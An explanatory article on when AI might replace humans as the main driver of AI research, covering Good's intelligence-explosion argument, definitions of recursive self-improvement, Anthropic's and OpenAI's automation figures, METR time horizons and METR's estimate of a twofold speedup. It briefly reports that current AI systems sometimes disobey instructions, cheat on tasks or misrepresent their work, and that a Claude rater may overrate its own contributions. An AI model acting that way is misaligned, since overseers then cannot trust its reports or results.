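# When AI might overtake humans as the main driver of progress in computing

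## What it would mean for humans to stop being the main drivers

AI research and development is all the work that produces new artificial intelligence (AI) systems, including ideas, code, data, experiments, training and evaluation. Until a few years ago, people did nearly all of it. Engineers have long used computers to design better computers, for example with chip-design software. AI systems now also write code and run experiments for the systems that will replace them. If their share of the work keeps growing, AI will eventually contribute more to progress in computing than people do. Researchers and governments want to know when that might happen, and whether progress would then speed up sharply, speed up a little, or slow down.

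When AI becomes the main driver of progress depends on what "main driver" means, because the term covers several events that may be years apart. AI could write most of a company's code long before the company could do without its researchers, and a company without researchers might still advance at a steady pace. Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster of AI progress who writes for the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, notes that for people who expect powerful AI within a few years, changing the definition can easily double or triple the median forecast.

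### How an AI system is made

Most of these systems are large language models, programs with billions of numbers that training adjusts until the program predicts text well and solves problems. A new model starts with an idea, such as a change to the way the model learns from its mistakes. Researchers first try the idea on a small model, where a failed test uses little computing power. They then combine the ideas that work in a large training run, which can occupy thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Staff evaluate the resulting model's abilities and check it for dangerous behaviour, and the company puts it to use. The first users are often the company's own researchers, who are already working on the next model, which makes the process a loop. *Research acceleration* (2026), from ChatGPT's maker OpenAI, describes much the same process and warns that a failure at any one step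 can hold up all of it.

*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on an expert workshop at Georgetown University, divides the work in the loop between research scientists, who form hypotheses, design experiments and interpret odd results, and research engineers, who write code, watch for crashes, fix bugs and collect data. AI has so far helped most with the engineering. The research group Epoch AI has listed more than sixty narrower tasks and rated how far current AI automates each one.

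Four terms come up often. *Compute* is computing power, and "research compute" is the part that a company uses for experiments. *Algorithmic efficiency* is how much a system can do with a given amount of compute. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. In CORE-Bench, for example, a model gets the code and data behind a published paper and has to reproduce the results. An *AI agent* is a model that can act over many steps without a person typing each instruction. For instance, it can run a program, read the error message and try again.

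*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) expresses the amount of AI labour as L = C × A, where C is the compute that runs it and A is its efficiency. If a company's chips can run 10,000 copies of a model that works about as well as a competent engineer, an algorithm that halves the compute each copy needs would give the company 20,000 such engineers without buying more chips. Those engineers could then look for the next algorithm, though they might not find it as easily as the last one.

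### Good's argument and the step it leaves out

The British mathematician I. J. Good gave the idea of a runaway loop its standard form in 1965, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. The argument is short enough to set out in full:

1. Suppose there is an "ultraintelligent" machine, one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those intellectual activities.
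3. So the machine could design even better machines. (People designed the first one, and it is a better designer than they are.)
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion", and human intelligence would fall far behind.
5. So the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

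Steps 1 to 3 are reasonably sound, at least if the first machine is not already as good as a machine can be. The move from step 3 to step 4 is weaker. Ord observes that Good leaves it implicit that the process repeats, with the second machine designing a third and so on. Even if it does repeat, an explosion need not follow. If the first machine scores 100, its successor scores 150, and each later gain is half the one before, the scores run 150, 175, 187.5 and never reach 200. There is no explosion, even though every machine designs a better one, as step 3 requires. If instead each machine scores 50% higher than the one that designed it, the tenth successor scores more than 5,700.

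Good's premises give no reason to expect the second series rather than the first, and they don't specify how long each round takes. If every successor took twice as long to design as the last, progress per year would slow even with gains of 50% a round. The argument therefore shows that an explosion is conceivable, but judging how likely it is requires measurement. Good himself thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. Later writers, including Vernor Vinge and Ray Kurzweil, offered their own dates.

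Good also started from a machine that outperforms every person at every intellectual task. The loop that exists today began well before any such machine, with systems that are very good at some parts of the research and poor at others.

### Weak and strong senses of "recursive self-improvement"

The loop is usually called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps make better AI, which then contributes more in turn. In the Harvard Gazette interview *Who knew self-improvement could be so terrifying?*, Jonathan Zittrain, who teaches law and computer science at Harvard, explains "recursive" using family trees. You list your ancestors by asking who your parents are, then who their parents are, and so on. Similarly, the current AI makes a child, which then makes its own. Zittrain also asks how anyone knows what counts as "better" from one generation to the next, particularly if each AI can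 refine the definition.

AI companies disagree about how much of the work AI must do before it counts as recursive self-improvement (RSI). The newspaper Mint reported in September 2026 that some count any feedback from AI into model improvement, while others mean AI that does the job with full autonomy. Elon Musk's description of xAI's Grok models fits the weaker definition. He said that each model "is built by the one before it", with people less and less in the loop, but made clear that the process was not yet fully automated. *When AI builds itself*, by Claude developer Anthropic, uses the stronger definition, a system that can design and develop its own successor "fully autonomously". By that definition, Anthropic says, "we are not there yet". OpenAI treats RSI as a matter of degree, writing of both "progress toward RSI" and "full RSI".

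Because definitions of recursive self-improvement differ, one executive can say it is under way and another that it has not started, and both can be right about the same facts. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) applied the term to AI that only speeds up AI research, and also quoted an Anthropic co-founder on AI that builds its successor alone. Ord deliberately uses the widest definition, which includes cases where people still do almost everything and cases where the gains soon fade. That is sensible for comparing every possible curve, but it makes the question of whether recursive self-improvement has begun nearly meaningless. Readers learn little from a claim about recursive self-improvement unless it specifies whether people still take part.

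### Four thresholds

**Majority contribution** is the point at which AI leads more than half of AI research and development under human supervision. "Leads" is fairly well defined by a scale that Epoch AI devised and Anthropic has adopted. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the scale as running from AL0, where AI is not involved, to AL5, where no human is in the loop. At AL3, AI does large portions of a task under close direction. At AL4, the "leads" level, it completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. In August 2026, Anthropic put about a quarter of its own research and development at AL4.

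**Full automation** is the point at which AI can do all AI research and development without humans. The definition concerns what AI can do, so people might still stay on as overseers or out of caution. Cotra uses a looser version that is easier to picture, in which the leading company could fire its entire technical staff and its progress would slow by less than 25%, a figure Cotra calls arbitrary.

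**Self-sustaining acceleration** is progress that keeps speeding up without growth in outside inputs such as human labour or compute. An **intelligence explosion** is an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. It is **software-driven** if it comes from better algorithms, data and code while the stock of chips stays roughly fixed.

A hypothetical company shows how one of these can be true without the next. The company spends twelve months on each generation of its model, three on staff work and nine waiting for experiments and training runs. Each generation improves on the last by the same proportion, and the company never adds chips or people.

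If AI takes over 60% of the staff's work and does it almost instantly, the cycle falls from 12 months to 10.2. AI now has majority contribution, but the company still needs its staff and moves only about 18% faster. If AI then takes over the remaining 40%, the cycle falls to nine months. Full automation therefore produces a one-time increase in speed, with no acceleration afterwards.

For progress to keep accelerating, each generation has to shorten the next cycle, perhaps by learning as much from fewer experiments. If each cycle is 2% shorter than the one before, ten cycles take almost seven years, and a cycle then still lasts more than seven months. This acceleration sustains itself, but hardly anyone outside the company would notice it. A 30% reduction is the only one of these cases that is an intelligence explosion. The sixth to tenth generations would all arrive within about four months,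 while the original staff would have needed five years to produce them.

The outcome depends on how long the waiting time is and how it changes, and neither can be determined from the invented numbers. The numbers are consistent with the more general economic model in Jones (2025), *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*. In that model, AI's effect on a field depends on the share of tasks it performs, how productive it is at them and how severe the bottlenecks are, so a large share alone does not guarantee a large effect. Participants in a workshop held by Toner and colleagues disagreed on this point. Some expected rapid progress towards very high automation and others an early plateau, though most agreed that an explosion was possible if no lasting bottleneck appeared.

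The four thresholds need not be crossed in a fixed order. Ord points out that if AI gave research a one-time, permanent tenfold speedup, the world would get a decade of human-only progress every year. Progress would follow the same curve as before, only faster. That would meet the definition of an intelligence explosion without any self-sustaining acceleration, and people might still be doing some of the work.

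### Who counts as the main driver

Even with the thresholds fixed, "main driver" needs a test, and at least three are in use.

The main driver could be whoever does most of the work. Majority contribution is a version of this definition, which is the easiest to count, but the answer depends heavily on the unit. OpenAI's agents logged 3.1 workdays for every human workday in mid-August 2026, so AI is already ahead there in hours. AI is well behind at Anthropic if the unit is tasks led from start to finish. Hours are the least informative measure of progress because agents may spend them on work nobody needed.

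Another test is whose removal would slow progress more. In Cotra's farming example, removing tractors and harvesters would probably cut yields by well over 90%, but removing people would cut them by 100%, since the machines would sit idle. The two losses add up to more than 100% because each side needs the other, so a machine can be nearly indispensable and still not be the main driver. Cotra defines three thresholds for AI. At *adequacy*, machines make at least some progress with no people at all. At *parity*, losing the AI would slow progress more than losing the people. At *supremacy*, output would rise if the people left, as in chess, where a human partner can now only make a computer play worse.

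Cotra guesses that AI research has not reached even adequacy, and that without people, large teams of agents would get stuck and progress would stop within weeks. But Cotra would not be greatly surprised to learn that AI research had already reached adequacy. No company will stop using human researchers to test this. Adequacy is still the most useful test for forecasting the pace of progress, because it concerns what progress depends on.

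Another measure is who chooses the direction: which problems to work on, which results to believe, and when to give up on an approach. People still make these choices at both Anthropic and OpenAI. The choices take little working time, so they barely show up in a count of hours or tasks, but they matter most to anyone worried about human control.

At OpenAI in the summer of 2026, AI worked more hours than people did, but people still chose the direction of the research. If Cotra is right, the research would also have stopped without the people, but not without the AI. OpenAI is working towards an automated researcher that, according to Fortune (2026), could set its own research questions. Such a system might choose a project's direction even though the project would stop without human engineers to keep the machines running.

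## What AI systems already do in AI research

AI systems now write most of the code in AI research and run many of the experiments, while people still choose the projects. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), which introduced the "leads" scale, divides the work into six phases: deciding what to work on, designing the study, building the code and datasets, running the training and tests, analysing the results, and communicating them. AI does almost all the work in some of these phases and very little in others.

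### From choosing a project to reporting it

AI works most independently in the building phase. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. Anthropic staff don't fully agree on how good that code is, but many think it was worse than their colleagues' code in late 2025 and had caught up by mid-2026. People still review the code, and an automated Claude reviewer now reads every proposed change first. When Anthropic tested the reviewer on old changes, it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of the claude.ai website.

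In the running phase, someone has to watch training runs, notice when one goes wrong and restart it. AI now does much of this troubleshooting. At Anthropic, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and an engineer gave Claude access to the cluster and a little text about the problem. Claude tested one setting at a time until it found the debugging flag responsible, then reproduced the crash and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, compared with the two to three days a person would normally have needed. At OpenAI, several teams used to hold office hours for researchers whose experiments had broken. Fewer people have come in 2026, and one team has stopped holding the sessions. The attendance evidence is anecdotal, but it reflects where researchers go for help, and a company can't inflate that as easily as a count of lines of code.

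AI needs more help with analysis. It is good at checking known results. On CORE-Bench, models reproduced about 20% of published results in 2024 and nearly all of them fifteen months later. Explaining an unexpected result is harder. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete, though it may take them hours or days.

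In the design phase, Claude can also work out a method for a loosely described engineering problem, so people often supply only the goal. Anthropic says that large gaps remain in its ability to choose the goal. At OpenAI, high-level planning still makes up a minimal share of what agents write. That share alone doesn't show that the agents plan badly, since researchers may not ask them to plan.

Anthropic has tested judgement more directly. Its staff went through real research sessions from early 2026 and picked 129 moments when the researcher had taken a wrong turn. They showed various Claude models the work up to each point and asked for the next step. Another Claude, which could see how the session ended, then judged whether the model or the researcher had chosen the better next step. The best model of November 2025 won 51% of the time, and the best of April 2026 won 64%. Because Anthropic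 chose only moments when the researcher had gone wrong, a score above 50% does not mean that Claude has better judgement than the researchers. The improvement between models is more informative, though choosing the next step in a debugging session is a much smaller decision than deciding what a team should build next quarter.

Evidence is thinnest for the communication phase. AI can draft a whole paper, as one of the tests below shows, but nobody has published a good measure of how well it keeps colleagues informed. Some of this work may disappear rather than be automated. Epoch AI points out that AI systems might not need to write memos for one another if they can share findings in other ways.

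Across all six phases, AI is less reliable than its best results suggest. Chan and colleagues note that current systems sometimes disobey instructions, cheat on tasks or misrepresent their work. These faults require more supervision than plain failures do, because a person also has to check work that appears successful. AI also can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own, according to Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish's summary of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). His post appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

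### Anthropic's 26% figure

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September 2026, contains the best-known attempt to measure AI's overall role in AI research with a single number. It reports that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development that August. When Claude leads, a person supervises, corrects its course and approves the result.

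Claude either led or collaborated, the next level down, on more than 90% of the work. Collaboration alone therefore accounted for at least 64%. Claude did none of the measured work with full autonomy, which, according to Mint, would have required it to identify a problem, decide what to do about it, develop and test a solution, and deploy it without human involvement.

Sources differ on how much of Anthropic's work on next-generation AI Claude led initially. Mint reports less than 1% in February, while The Indian Express' *Claude now leads a quarter of Anthropic's work on next-generation AI* and Chan and colleagues report 1% in March. Both figures can be true, and either way the share rose by about 25 percentage points in roughly half a year.

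Anthropic's models rated the work using internal records such as Slack messages. Claude may rate its own contributions too generously, and Slack threads often leave out the conversations in which people worked out what to do. Epoch AI calls its own ratings "quite subjective", and Anthropic describes its index as a prototype.

Even if every rating is right, the steep rise in the share of work rated "leads" doesn't necessarily mean that Claude's ability rose steeply. If Claude was just below that level on a large group of tasks in March, a modest improvement would move them all past the threshold at once. Much of the work was still at the collaborating level in August, so the share could jump again, but the figure gives little indication of how close any of those tasks are to the threshold.

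The zero for full autonomy is ambiguous in a different way, because it depends on Anthropic's rules as well as Claude's abilities. A task can reach that level only if the company lets AI deploy the result with nobody involved, and a cautious company might refuse long after AI had become able to do the work.

In August, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's most-used internal platform at any one time, too many for staff to follow step by step. The people supervising them see the request, some of the intermediate work, and the result. An automated monitor screens every action before it happens, and it blocked about one decision in 47,000.

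### How often agents succeed without help

OpenAI has published evidence on how often agents finish the tasks researchers give them. In September 2026, the company said it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The success rates give an idea of how much direction such a system needs.

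OpenAI used an AI classifier to review researchers' sessions with agents from January to July. The classifier grouped tasks by how long a person would probably take, and recorded whether the agent succeeded and whether anyone had to intervene. OpenAI excluded tasks with unclear outcomes. Agents generally succeeded more often over the period, but more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the last six months involved at least one intervention.

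Ramez Naam, a futurist and science-fiction author, pointed out that in the same data, agents working without help succeeded 86% of the time on tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. If a project consisted of 20 such tasks, and any failure would ruin it, an agent would finish only about 5% of projects alone. This is too pessimistic, because real agents can notice a mistake and go back, but it shows why Naam thinks unaided AI is still a long way from doing research that lasts weeks or months.

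OpenAI's agents have improved since then. In a November follow-up, the company reported that agents succeeded unaided on 46% of tasks of two to four hours in October, up from 23% in March. Agents still do much better at some kinds of work than others. For instance, they are very good at troubleshooting OpenAI's research infrastructure, where a fix either works or doesn't.

Anthropic's equivalent figures look better. By May 2026, Claude succeeded on 76% of the most open-ended tasks that staff gave it, up 50 percentage points in six months. A session counted as a success only if a Claude judge found that the agent had clearly done what the user wanted without correction. Anthropic had earlier found that the success rate on its staff's hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session.

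Anthropic's and OpenAI's results are hard to compare, so they don't show that Claude is far ahead of OpenAI's models. Anthropic groups tasks by how open-ended they are and OpenAI groups them by length, and an open-ended task can still be short. Each company also relies on an AI judge whose standards outsiders can't inspect. The trend within each company is more reliable than any comparison between the two, and both trends are steep.

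### How METR derives a time horizon

An AI system's average success rate depends on which tasks are included. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tries to avoid this problem by measuring a system's *time horizon*. This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the system completes at a stated success rate.

METR first needs tasks of very different lengths. According to Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*, the original study combined three sets of tasks, including one of 66 small software steps that take a person 1 to 30 seconds and RE-Bench, a set of research problems on which most experts can make progress in eight hours.

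METR hired programmers and timed them on tasks, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. One task, which took people about eight hours, was to write custom code for graphics chips to speed up a program that tests trading strategies on past data, without losing any of the program's functions.

AI systems then attempt the same tasks, and METR fits an S-shaped curve to the results, with the chance of success falling as the human time rises. One way to write such a curve is

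p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

where p is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs, and k sets how steeply success falls. When t equals h, p is exactly one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is the shorter task length at which the curve passes through 0.8.

GPT-2, from 2019, had a 50% horizon of about two seconds. GPT-5, from 2025, had one of around three hours, and Claude Opus 4.6, from early 2026, about 12 hours. Claude Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours at 50% and three hours at 80%. METR said the 50% figure was at the upper end of what it could measure without new tasks, so the true value might be much higher. Models released since are stronger still. Naam estimates 80% horizons of about four hours for GPT-5.6 Sol and 11 hours for GPT-6 Astra. These estimates are conversions from Epoch AI's overall capability index, using the rule of thumb that the horizon doubles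 with every five points, and nobody has measured them directly.

The hours in a 16-hour horizon measure how long the tasks take people, and the AI may finish much sooner. The horizon applies to tasks like METR's, which are mostly software tasks with a clear way to tell success from failure, so it does not mean that the AI can do anything a person can do in 16 hours.

### Why horizons are so much shorter inside OpenAI

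Forecasters often extend the trend in time horizons to estimate when AI will automate research, but Naam argues that the horizons don't hold for real research. On OpenAI's internal tasks, the 80% horizon was roughly 15 minutes over the first seven months of 2026, and about the same in July alone. By comparison, Naam estimates a benchmark horizon of four hours for GPT-5.6 Sol, which is 16 times as long, and METR measured three hours for Mythos Preview, which is 12 times as long. Naam concludes that AI research at OpenAI is at least ten times harder than benchmarks suggest, but admits that the comparison isn't like for like.

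The size of the gap is striking, but there are several reasons to doubt that all of it comes from harder work.

- **What counts as success.** In METR's tests, nobody steps in, and the agent passes or fails on its final result. In Naam's figure, a task counts only if no researcher intervened. Researchers sometimes intervene because they are impatient or have changed their minds, and some of those agents would have succeeded if left alone.
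- **Whose time sets the length.** METR timed hired programmers on unfamiliar problems. OpenAI's lengths are estimates for its own kind of work, and if the imagined person already knows the codebase, a job that would take a newcomer two hours might count as 20 minutes. The same task would then look much shorter in OpenAI's data.
- **How messy the tasks are.** This is the part of the gap that supports Naam. Epoch AI makes the same point about METR's tasks: training a small model is very different from coordinating five projects at once, among a million lines of code, with no clear criterion for success.

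Separate evidence suggests that benchmark success overstates usefulness. SWE-bench, a standard benchmark, gives a model a real bug report and checks its fix with automated tests, which a fix can pass even if engineers would not want to maintain the code. Chan and colleagues cite work by Whitfill and others, who found that many fixes that pass would not be good enough to go into the real codebase.

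The choice of an 80% success rate also makes the gap look larger. If OpenAI's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks in October, their 50% horizon was probably around two hours. Fifteen minutes and two hours can therefore both be fair estimates of the horizon for broadly the same agents, depending on how much failure the user accepts. Research managers may accept frequent failures when they can spot them quickly and try again.

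Even after this adjustment, OpenAI's agents fall short of METR's curve on short tasks. A curve that passes through 50% at 16 hours and 80% at three hours would put success on 15-minute tasks at about 97%, but the agents managed about 80%. These failures are hard to explain by a lack of skill, since the same kind of model can often do work that takes a person a day. Missing context seems a more likely cause. For example, an agent may not know which of four similar scripts the team uses.

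The internal horizon also seems to be growing. If success rates fall with task length about as steeply as on METR's tasks, the rise from 23% to 46% means that OpenAI's internal horizon grew about 3.5-fold between March and October, doubling about every four months. Anthropic reports much the same rate for benchmark horizons. This rough calculation uses only two data points, but it suggests that the horizon on real research lags behind the benchmark horizon by a fairly steady factor. If so, Naam is right about how far AI has got, but a 16-fold gap is only four doublings, which would delay the benchmark-based forecasts by a year or two rather than refute them.

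### Tests of whole research projects

Unlike these measures, a few tests cover a project from the first question to the final result, at least on a small scale. They differ mainly in how much people decide in advance and in who or what judges the result.

The simplest design is a loop in which every attempt is scored the same way. In autoresearch, a project by OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy, an agent edits the code that trains a small language model, runs a short training session, keeps the edit if the model has improved, and tries again. Anthropic gives every new Claude model a similar task, which is to make a small model's training code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times faster on average. By April 2026, Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled researcher would need four to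 eight hours to make it four times faster.

AI already far outperforms people in this kind of loop. But the loop works because a computer can score each attempt within minutes, so the agent can try hundreds of ideas that fail. Nothing in the loop prompts the agent to check whether the score is worth improving, even though a change that helps a small model in a short run may do nothing for a large one.

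In Anthropic's automated weak-to-strong researcher, from April 2026, the agents did much more on their own. They studied whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, which matters because people may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. A method is scored by how much it closes the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. If those were 60% and 80% accuracy, for example, a method that reached 70% would have closed half of the gap.

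Two human researchers spent about a week on the problem and recovered roughly 23%, while a team of Claude agents recovered 97%. The agents proposed hypotheses, designed every experiment, shared findings and tried again. They worked for a combined 800 hours and used about $18,000 of compute, or around $22 an hour.

Anthropic calls this the first demonstration of Claude running an open-ended research project from end to end. It is the strongest result of its kind, but the comparison with people was uneven. Two people worked for a week, perhaps 80 hours in total, which is a tenth of the time the agents had. People also chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, so the agents could always measure their progress. The winning result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models, which is a serious limitation because those are the models a company would want to use it on. The agents may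 have found a method that works mainly on the models in the test. People make that mistake too, though usually with scores lower than the agents' 97%.

In March 2026, Lu and colleagues described the AI Scientist in *Nature*. It is an automated pipeline that generates research ideas, runs the experiments and writes the paper, without a set score to aim for. One of its papers passed peer review at a workshop at a leading machine-learning conference. Chan and colleagues call it an early proof of concept, which seems about right. Workshops welcome preliminary work and are usually easier to get into than the conference itself, and reviewers judge the written paper and seldom rerun the experiments. Acceptance shows that the pipeline can produce a paper that experts find respectable, but a company trying to train a better model needs findings that are true and important, and a workshop review is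 a poor test of either.

Shadow evaluations used stricter judges. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote two papers on human researchers' own questions, and the researchers rejected both. Two papers are far too few to estimate a success rate, and the researchers may have preferred the approach they would have taken themselves. But they knew the questions better than a workshop reviewer would, so they were less likely to be misled by a plausible write-up.

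## How much faster AI progress has become

In 2026, METR spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic and concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before. This is the best public estimate of how much faster models are improving, which success rates and time horizons don't measure because they only show what AI can do on a given task. METR credits AI with most of the speedup, though there is less evidence for that.

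### From faster work to faster progress

Suppose Claude lets a researcher write the code for an experiment in ten minutes instead of two hours. If no chips are free until Thursday, the experiment still starts on Thursday. The researcher can use the spare time to prepare more experiments, but they probably chose the most promising ones first, so they will learn less from the extra ones on average. Somebody also has to review the extra code. So everyone in a company could work several times faster while its models improved only slightly faster.

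A speed-up factor is based on results rather than on these steps. It is the current pace of AI progress divided by the pace in a stated earlier period. If a company's models used to gain 10 points a year on some scale and now gain 20, the factor is 2, meaning the company now makes two years of its earlier progress every year. The factor depends on the scale, the earlier period and whose models are measured.

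A twofold speedup doesn't show that progress is still accelerating, since it could reflect a one-time jump. It also doesn't show that any acceleration is self-sustaining, since the company may have kept adding chips and staff.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published their assessment on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people. METR accepted no payment but used Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyze data.

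The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes METR's summary of the information it could see at Anthropic, which included benchmark scores for unreleased models, training compute, headcount, code volumes, spending on agents, and the company's own estimates of algorithmic efficiency. METR also interviewed about 15 key staff. Anthropic withheld a few items that it considered too sensitive.

To measure progress, METR used AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI built the original to combine many benchmarks into one score per model, using a method from exam design called item response theory. A common form of the equation is

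s = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where s is the model's expected score on a benchmark, C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a sets how steeply scores rise with capability. A computer then finds the values of C, D and a that best fit all the scores at once. If a is 0.1, a model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. A model 10 points better should score 73%, and one 20 points better 88%. The gains on any one benchmark shrink as models approach full marks, but the index can keep rising as long as harder benchmarks are available.

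Anthropic's version of the index covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, according to the reference page *Epoch AI*. Most of the models come from Epoch AI's public data, and most of the benchmarks are Anthropic's own. Few scores connect the two sets, so numbers on Anthropic's index can't be compared directly with those on Epoch AI's. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration*, the writer Benjamin Todd guesses that Anthropic's version includes more coding and agent tasks. If so, it gives extra weight to the abilities most useful in AI research, which Anthropic probably also works hardest to improve.

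METR found that scores on the index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* quotes METR as saying that Anthropic made as much benchmark progress in the past year as it had between October 2023 and October 2025.

Much of the evidence comes from models that the public has never used. Anthropic had put the speedup factor at 1.7 when it released Haiku 5.5, and METR got a higher figure because it added newer, unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* reports that three of these, code-named Models 2, 3 and 4, finished training between July and October. Mowshowitz argues that the public models alone were consistent with a single jump at Claude Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace,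 but that the unreleased models rule this out. The unreleased models do make a single jump much less plausible, though three models are not many to base a new trend on.

The confidence interval covers only the statistical uncertainty within one method. When METR varied its analysis choices, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. Overall, METR judges that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3. This wider range is more useful than the confidence interval because it allows for the possibility that the index itself is misleading.

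### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the higher pace of AI progress. Anthropic was already adding training compute before October 2025, and steady growth contributes to both the old pace and the new one, so only faster growth could help explain the increase. Hiring and the compute spent on experiments are separate inputs, and either could still account for some of the change.

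METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. It found that interviews and staff surveys were consistent with AI doubling the pace of progress, but it thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025. When Anthropic presented Mythos Preview in April 2026, it attributed the gains it could identify to human research. AI's contribution seems to have grown since then. Staff told METR that AI helped mainly as an assistant and that few of its contributions were fully autonomous, although there were signs that this would soon change.

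The 80% is AI's share of the increase in pace, not of all progress. The following arithmetic is not METR's, but it uses METR's central figures. The new pace is 1.9 times the old one, an increase of 0.9. AI accounts for 80% of that increase, or 0.72, so losing AI would slow Anthropic from 1.9 to about 1.18, a drop of about 38%.

The result depends heavily on the speed-up factor. With the same 80%, losing AI would slow progress by only 18% if the factor were 1.3, and by 53% if it were 3. All these figures are probably somewhat low, because Anthropic's researchers already had some help from AI during the earlier period. Staff who have reorganised their work around agents might also struggle to return to their old pace.

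Removing the people would slow progress far more than removing the AI. If Cotra is right that agents working alone would get stuck within weeks, progress would fall by nearly 100% without people. By the removal test, people are therefore still the main drivers, even at the top of METR's range. A higher speed-up factor alone would not change this, because agents would also have to keep the research going by themselves.

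### Reasons to doubt the estimate

Outsiders can't check most of the evidence. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. According to ETV Bharat, Anthropic co-founder McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but said that publishing the causes of the speed-up would have given other companies a roadmap for going faster. That concern is reasonable, though keeping the causes secret also serves Anthropic's commercial interests.

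Mowshowitz thinks METR is hinting that the redacted evidence makes a stronger case than the published evidence. That may be true, but METR also wrote that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and that neither its own researchers nor Anthropic's were sure how to put it together. METR's staff also disagreed among themselves. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Markus Brinsa, 2026) attributes the estimate of a roughly twofold speedup to most, but not all, of the staff who worked on the assessment.

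METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, according to Mowshowitz. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had predicted a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. METR's surprise counts in the estimate's favour, because people who expect a small effect are less likely to have chosen their methods to produce a large one.

The benchmarks are a more serious problem. AECI consists of tasks that a computer or a language model can grade, and METR warns that it may exaggerate improvement, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Companies can train models most easily on tasks with gradable answers, so scores could rise quickly while progress on messier work, such as deciding which of five projects to drop, stayed much the same. Better models may make this gap harder to detect. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty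 and colleagues, 2026) concludes from METR's tests of public models that the abilities relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure.

METR also acknowledges that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the current pace look more impressive than it is. Epoch AI tested four measures of AI capability against a straight-line trend from 2023 onwards and found strong evidence of acceleration in three. The best explanation seemed to be the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. These models started with a one-off jump in performance and then improved two to three times as fast as others.

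Reasoning models arrived partway through METR's baseline period, so the baseline may mix a slow stretch with a faster one. As a hypothetical example, if Anthropic's pace was 0.7 in the first half of the period and 1.3 in the second, for an average of 1, a current pace of 1.9 would be less than 1.5 times the pace just before October 2025. One human discovery could therefore account for part of what looks like a recent speed-up.

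METR's estimate also falls, from 1.9 to 1.4, when it includes models from all developers instead of only Anthropic's. Bot Mutiny reports METR's two possible explanations, that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. If the earlier scores were too low, Anthropic's own speed-up is smaller than 1.9. In either case, 1.9 is not a good estimate for the whole industry.

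METR assessed only Anthropic, and OpenAI's success rates for agents can't tell us how much faster OpenAI's progress has become. An agent that completes twice as many tasks without help may save its users a lot of time without doubling the rate at which OpenAI's models improve.

Revenue is another possible check, since customers pay more for more useful models. Todd found that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. But Todd points out that OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so the combined growth rate rises as Anthropic becomes a larger part of the total, even if neither company speeds up. For example, if Anthropic starts with a tenth of the two companies' revenue and grows tenfold a year while OpenAI grows 3.5-fold, their combined revenue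 grows about 4.2-fold in the first year and 5.1-fold in the second.

METR's estimate could also be too low, particularly if AI takes over more of the research and speeds it up further. METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months, but its understanding changed several times during the assessment and it is not confident about this.

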